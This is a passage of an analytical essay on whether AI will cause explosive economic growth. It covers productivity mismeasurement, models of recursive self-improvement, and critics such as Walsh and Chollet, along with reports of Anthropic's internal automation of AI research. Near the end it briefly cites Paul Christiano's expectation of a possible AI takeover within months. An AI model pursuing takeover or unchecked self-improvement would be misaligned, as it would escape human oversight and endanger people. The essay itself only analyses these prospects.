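Free services are harder to value because they have no price. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people how much money they would need to give up various services. The median answer was about $17,500 for a year without search engines. For Facebook, it was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The researchers paid some participants to stop using Facebook.

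These answers are good evidence that people benefit from things GDP leaves out, but we can't simply add them to GDP. People would also demand a great deal to give up tap water, and GDP counts only what they pay for it. The increase in these benefits matters more for growth than their size. Brynjolfsson and others estimated that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2004. The upper figure is about 7 per cent of the slowdown. Including several other services of similar value would raise growth noticeably, but growth would still be far from explosive.

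In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson compared estimates of the benefits missing from economic statistics with the output lost to the slowdown. Had output per hour kept growing at its earlier pace, the American economy would have been about $3 trillion larger by 2015. Published estimates of the value of internet services fell far short of this. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more information technology. If free digital goods were hiding the growth, one would expect the countries with the most of them to have the largest apparent slowdowns.

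Measurement errors can explain a productivity slowdown only if they have grown. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) that official statistics also missed a good deal of progress in computer hardware before 2004. The United States made more of its own hardware then, so correcting the errors raised growth more in the earlier period and made the slowdown look slightly worse.

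### Returns that arrive late

The missing growth may instead be delayed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly factories benefited from electricity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories.

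*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a theory of why statistics first understate and later overstate the productivity of firms that reorganise around a technology such as AI. Suppose a firm moves ten of its 100 workers from making products to reorganising the business around AI. Measured output falls by a tenth while hours stay the same, so the firm looks less productive. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but the statistics don't count it as output. Later, when the reorganised firm makes more products, it looks more productive than it is, because the statistics also leave out the investment that made this possible.

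Rock and his colleagues estimated that counting such investments in computers and software would make American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent higher than the official figure. Spread over 25 years, this would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This correction is much larger than free goods seem to justify, and large enough to change how we see an ordinary slowdown.

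Supporters can also use the theory of delayed returns to excuse any disappointing result, since nobody knows in advance how long the delay should be. The returns from electricity took about forty years to appear. If AI took as long from the release of ChatGPT, the statistics could look ordinary until the 2060s without contradicting the theory. Supporters need evidence from individual firms, because those that reorganised first should already be seeing gains.

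In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Executives can only guess at such effects, and they may be thinking of tools that are already out of date. Still, they know their own firms well, and they don't seem to expect explosive productivity growth.

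According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American corporations outside finance made 17.8 per cent more profit per unit of output in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while their output per hour rose by only 3.1 per cent. AI may have contributed to the rise in profits, but hourly pay at these companies also didn't keep up with inflation, which raises profits without any new technology. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't wouldn't show how much AI contributed either. Yotzov and his colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so the difference would include an advantage those firms already had.

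## Does AI that does AI research change the argument?

Surveys of firms measure what AI has done for its buyers, but AI companies also use computing to improve AI itself. A computer a thousand times faster adds nothing for a user whose spreadsheet already recalculates instantly. But a laboratory whose researchers are programs could use it to run a thousand times as many of them, and they might find the next thousandfold gain. This possibility is the best reply to the claim that faster computers eventually stop being useful. Whether it leads to runaway improvement depends on how much harder each discovery is than the one before.

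### From Good's argument to a four-year series

I. J. Good overstated the case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. The better machine also faces a harder problem, because its designers have already made the easiest improvements.

In the speed explosion that Hutter took from Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, the researchers are programs that run twice as fast after each doubling, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, or four years in all. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, or eight years in all. If each takes exactly twice as much as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each takes three times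 as much, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on, and progress slows down. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can therefore accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work.

The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law is a weaker objection than it looks. Each two-year doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If programs that ran twice as fast after each doubling had done all the research, each doubling would have taken 0.57 times as long as the previous one, and all the doublings together would have taken less than five years. The stronger objection is that chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, which don't speed up when researchers think faster.

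### When each doubling takes less time

Improving AI software doesn't require a new factory, so most recent models focus on software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual model, adapted from an equation Jones published in 1995. In this model, A is the efficiency of AI, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

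λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. Suppose it is 0.7. Twice as many researchers then make about 1.62 times as much progress. If β is 0.5, doubling A also makes further improvement harder, which cuts the growth rate to 0.71 times what it would otherwise be. The two effects multiply to 1.15, so growth is faster and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.8, they multiply to 0.93 and the next doubling takes 1.07 times as long.

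The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Total improvement in A | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.7, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 7.6 years | 30 years | 97.5 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

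Each doubling takes less time than the last only if λ is greater than β. But if λ is slightly less than β, the loop still makes AI a thousand times as efficient within 14 years, which would be extraordinary progress in any other industry. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first, since the third doubling takes nine months in the accelerating case and nearly fourteen in the other. λ and β can also change, so a loop could accelerate at first and then slow down.

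In this model, A represents efficiency, not intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the result as a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows while each stays equally able. The paper suggests that the model may be a lower bound, because AI could also use some of its research to become more intelligent. This inference is reasonable if intelligence isn't much harder to improve than efficiency.

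### How quickly one generation can replace another

The infinite value in the table requires improvements to arrive with no delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for the time one trip around the loop takes. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, A stays finite on every date, however large the improvements become.

Suppose that each generation doubles A and takes at least a month. In the faster case in the table, this limit starts to matter after 18 doublings, about seven years in. From then on A doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth, so there is no singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But people would still have little time to react, because A has already grown about 260,000-fold by then and grows another 4,000-fold in the following year.

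A minimum training time of several months would be more of an obstacle. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training an AI system from scratch takes months, but they think workarounds are possible. Better algorithms could also shorten training runs. Companies have often used such gains to train larger models instead, but a company that cared most about speed could choose shorter runs.

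### Objections from diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't justified their growth assumptions, but he doesn't claim that diminishing returns rule one out. The *Summary* of his paper includes his answers to fellow philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose advantage in intelligence over the average person was small compared with his advantage in what he could design. Thorstad replies that this example is evidence for the relationship at only one level of intelligence, while runaway growth requires it to hold at every step. Also, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design the first computer.

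Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant amount of design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, and concluded that cleverer designers should double it faster. Thorstad points out that the effort had increased enormously. But the increase per doubling was small enough that Bostrom's conclusion could still be true.

In the discussion below the summary, Jaime Sevilla replied that standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find. This requires that AI can do most economically useful work and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that this was a claim about the economy, while his paper was about machine intelligence. Thorstad's answer separates two claims that people often confuse, but the mathematics of Sevilla's argument applies to a laboratory as well as to an economy.

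Another reader asked what evidence Thorstad would accept before an explosion had begun. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Someone who waits for decisive evidence may therefore get it too late to use it, although this difficulty doesn't make the scenarios more likely.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives a simple example of how a system could keep improving forever and still gain little. If the first redesign raises the system's intelligence by half, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. It approaches 2 but never reaches it. The four-year series applies the same arithmetic to the time between improvements. If the time between improvements and their size both halve at each step, the system completes infinitely many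 redesigns in four years and ends up only twice as intelligent.

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, considers it among the strongest arguments that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns tasks. A program that recognises speech can't redesign the method it learned by, and people find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. The distinction still holds, but his evidence is out of date. In 2016 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, had done nothing to improve itself. Models now write much of the code that companies use to train their successors. Walsh doubted that AI would improve itself at a runaway pace, but he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

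### Linear science on exponential resources

Chollet (2012) argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific understanding advanced only linearly in the twentieth century, even though the number of scientists grew exponentially and their computers improved exponentially. People didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. In his view, growing resources and better tools roughly offset the increasing difficulty of important discoveries.

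Chollet, an AI researcher, illustrates this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

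Chollet calls the simulated decline exponential, but an exponential decline would have a constant ratio, and here the second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first while the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. Some decline is certain because the simulated field has a fixed number of discoveries and everyone takes the best ones available. Since the simulation assumes a finite field, it can't show whether AI research is finite in that way. Chollet says that new fields open up, but argues that they too become exponentially harder to find.

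Chollet then applies the idea to an AI that rewrites itself. Each discovery makes the next one faster, but each is also worth less. If every discovery is worth 80 per cent of the last, all of them together are worth only five times the first. As the AI's total knowledge approaches this ceiling, the AI stops getting faster while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. He accepts that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. This concession is larger than he suggests, because an early phase that raised efficiency a millionfold would be enough to change the world.

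AI software has not shown much sign of a nearby ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. If each doubling counts as one step, progress has been linear and took exponentially growing resources, just as Chollet says. But runaway progress is still possible. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of AI systems doing the research, the research itself would supply the exponentially growing resources.

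### How large are the returns?

Whether the loop would supply enough depends on the ratio λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. A return of 2 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency twice. If AI did all the research and the return were above 1, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last. When growth is steady, one can estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

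Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that research effort, counting both people and chips, also triples. This gives a return of 1, the threshold for overcoming diminishing returns. Both growth rates are rough, so the actual return could be above or below 1.

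People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues add a test for the present situation. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain acceleration without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must double the effective research effort, raising it by about 15 per cent per point.

The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI wasn't making them any more productive in February 2025, their productivity has since doubled about every eight points, a gain of 9 per cent per point. By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself and would have to be a little under twice as strong to do so.

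The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table applies the same method to other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
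| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages, in a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the supposed gain of 9 per cent would be enough, but Cunningham and colleagues say that figure is probably too high. The fourfold figure is what staff believe about their own work, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such effects.

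Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If 1.4 is right, the gain is only 2 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be about seven times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is similar, at roughly five to ten times. Much of the disagreement about how close the loop is to sustaining itself can therefore come from different estimates of how much faster researchers really work.

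An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain over those points would average 17 per cent per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Does research need more chips?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, so a laboratory with a million programs and too few chips might not learn much faster than one with a thousand. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

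Experiments use a lot of computing, but this doesn't show that they limit progress. A company with few researchers and many chips will run many experiments, including some that a more careful researcher would skip. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

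Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. Adding many AI researchers would help very little if the answers were 10, 80 and 100 per cent, but a great deal if they were 60, 30 and 100 per cent. Laboratories could also test this by randomly assigning teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing, though that would be expensive.

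Supporters of the runaway argument reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This works as long as results from small experiments carry over to large models. If laboratories have to test every idea at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, they gain much less.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved more for very large models than for small ones, which suggests that the gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. In that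 case, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms that nobody had enough computing to benefit from.

The past may be misleading, however, because laboratories had rapidly growing supplies of chips and so had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms, but nobody knows how many they would find.

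AI might also help with only some parts of the work, in which case the other parts would limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then is held back by the tasks AI can't yet do. They also note that some techniques can yield only small gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

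Some experiments also have to run in order because one depends on the result of another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, cites an Epoch AI report by Phil Trammell, who makes the point in its title that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. In the model, such limits are a reason to expect a low λ. Faster programs would help more than extra ones here, but only if the experiments also ran faster.

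### What AI companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development is automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

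To produce this figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from Slack and other internal records for July and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each category was. One limit of this method is that a model may not be the best judge of its own contribution, even when a different copy does the grading.

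The share of tasks that AI leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could add considerably more. But some AI-led tasks may be ones nobody would have bothered to do without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that doubled its pull requests.

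Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to do next, which bears on Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving how one learns. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This advantage is useful but falls far short of the ability to run a laboratory.

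None of this measures the speed of progress directly. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In September, Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

METR's report on Anthropic's internal data has since made that position harder to defend. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. Anthropic's own index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so if the guess is right, it would have risen about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the data behind the guess.

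In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–25, and says that if so, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a single doubling is different from a runaway, because a score that used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28 is still rising in a straight line. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would increase again as the models improved, without a matching increase in staff or chips. Companies have been adding both, so to tell whether an acceleration was self-sustaining, an outsider would need to know how much of each went into every new model.

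People who study the same evidence expect very different things. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has been costing more and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from nearly useless to solving famous problems within a few years. The comparison works well for problems that a computer can check quickly, but less well for experiments that take weeks or for deciding which abilities a new model should have.

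thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who disputed Felten's post on the singularity, now expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause. The blog's author puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the most likely outcome. He adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the predicted date. The table of doublings supports him, since changing β from 0.5 to 0.8 moves a millionfold gain from 7 years away to 42.

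### Faster AI progress and everyone else

If AI can do AI research well enough to speed up its own improvement, that would answer people who think computing has run out of difficult uses, because the research could use any amount of computing. People outside the laboratories still might not benefit at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that help the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to run. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. AI might then settle old mathematical questions but progress slowly in work that is harder to check. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly doubts that automating AI research would soon produce superintelligence in every field.

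The two kinds of ability could still be connected. A system built to score well on research tests might discover how to learn from a few examples, as people do, which would help in almost any job. Software is itself a large industry, too. So a narrow acceleration would probably bring substantial benefits, but their size would depend on what was discovered, not how quickly.

Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* gives a small early example from the summer of 2026, when an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Most people still commuted, worked at a screen and collected a salary much as before, and the United States had slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier. New abilities may simply take time to spread, but the mathematical result was a poor guide to how much the economy had changed.

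The loop also depends on outside money. Better AI can earn revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger version of their model and note that laboratories currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, not revenue. Local opposition can also slow the loop, and it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

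While investors keep paying, laboratories can use enormous computing power to build AI that is better at AI research, whether or not anyone else has much use for it yet. Eventually customers have to want what that research produces. Revenue understates how much they already value AI, since a study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them. But users value chatbots for their answers, and a laboratory could double the speed of its research for years before those answers became twice as useful.
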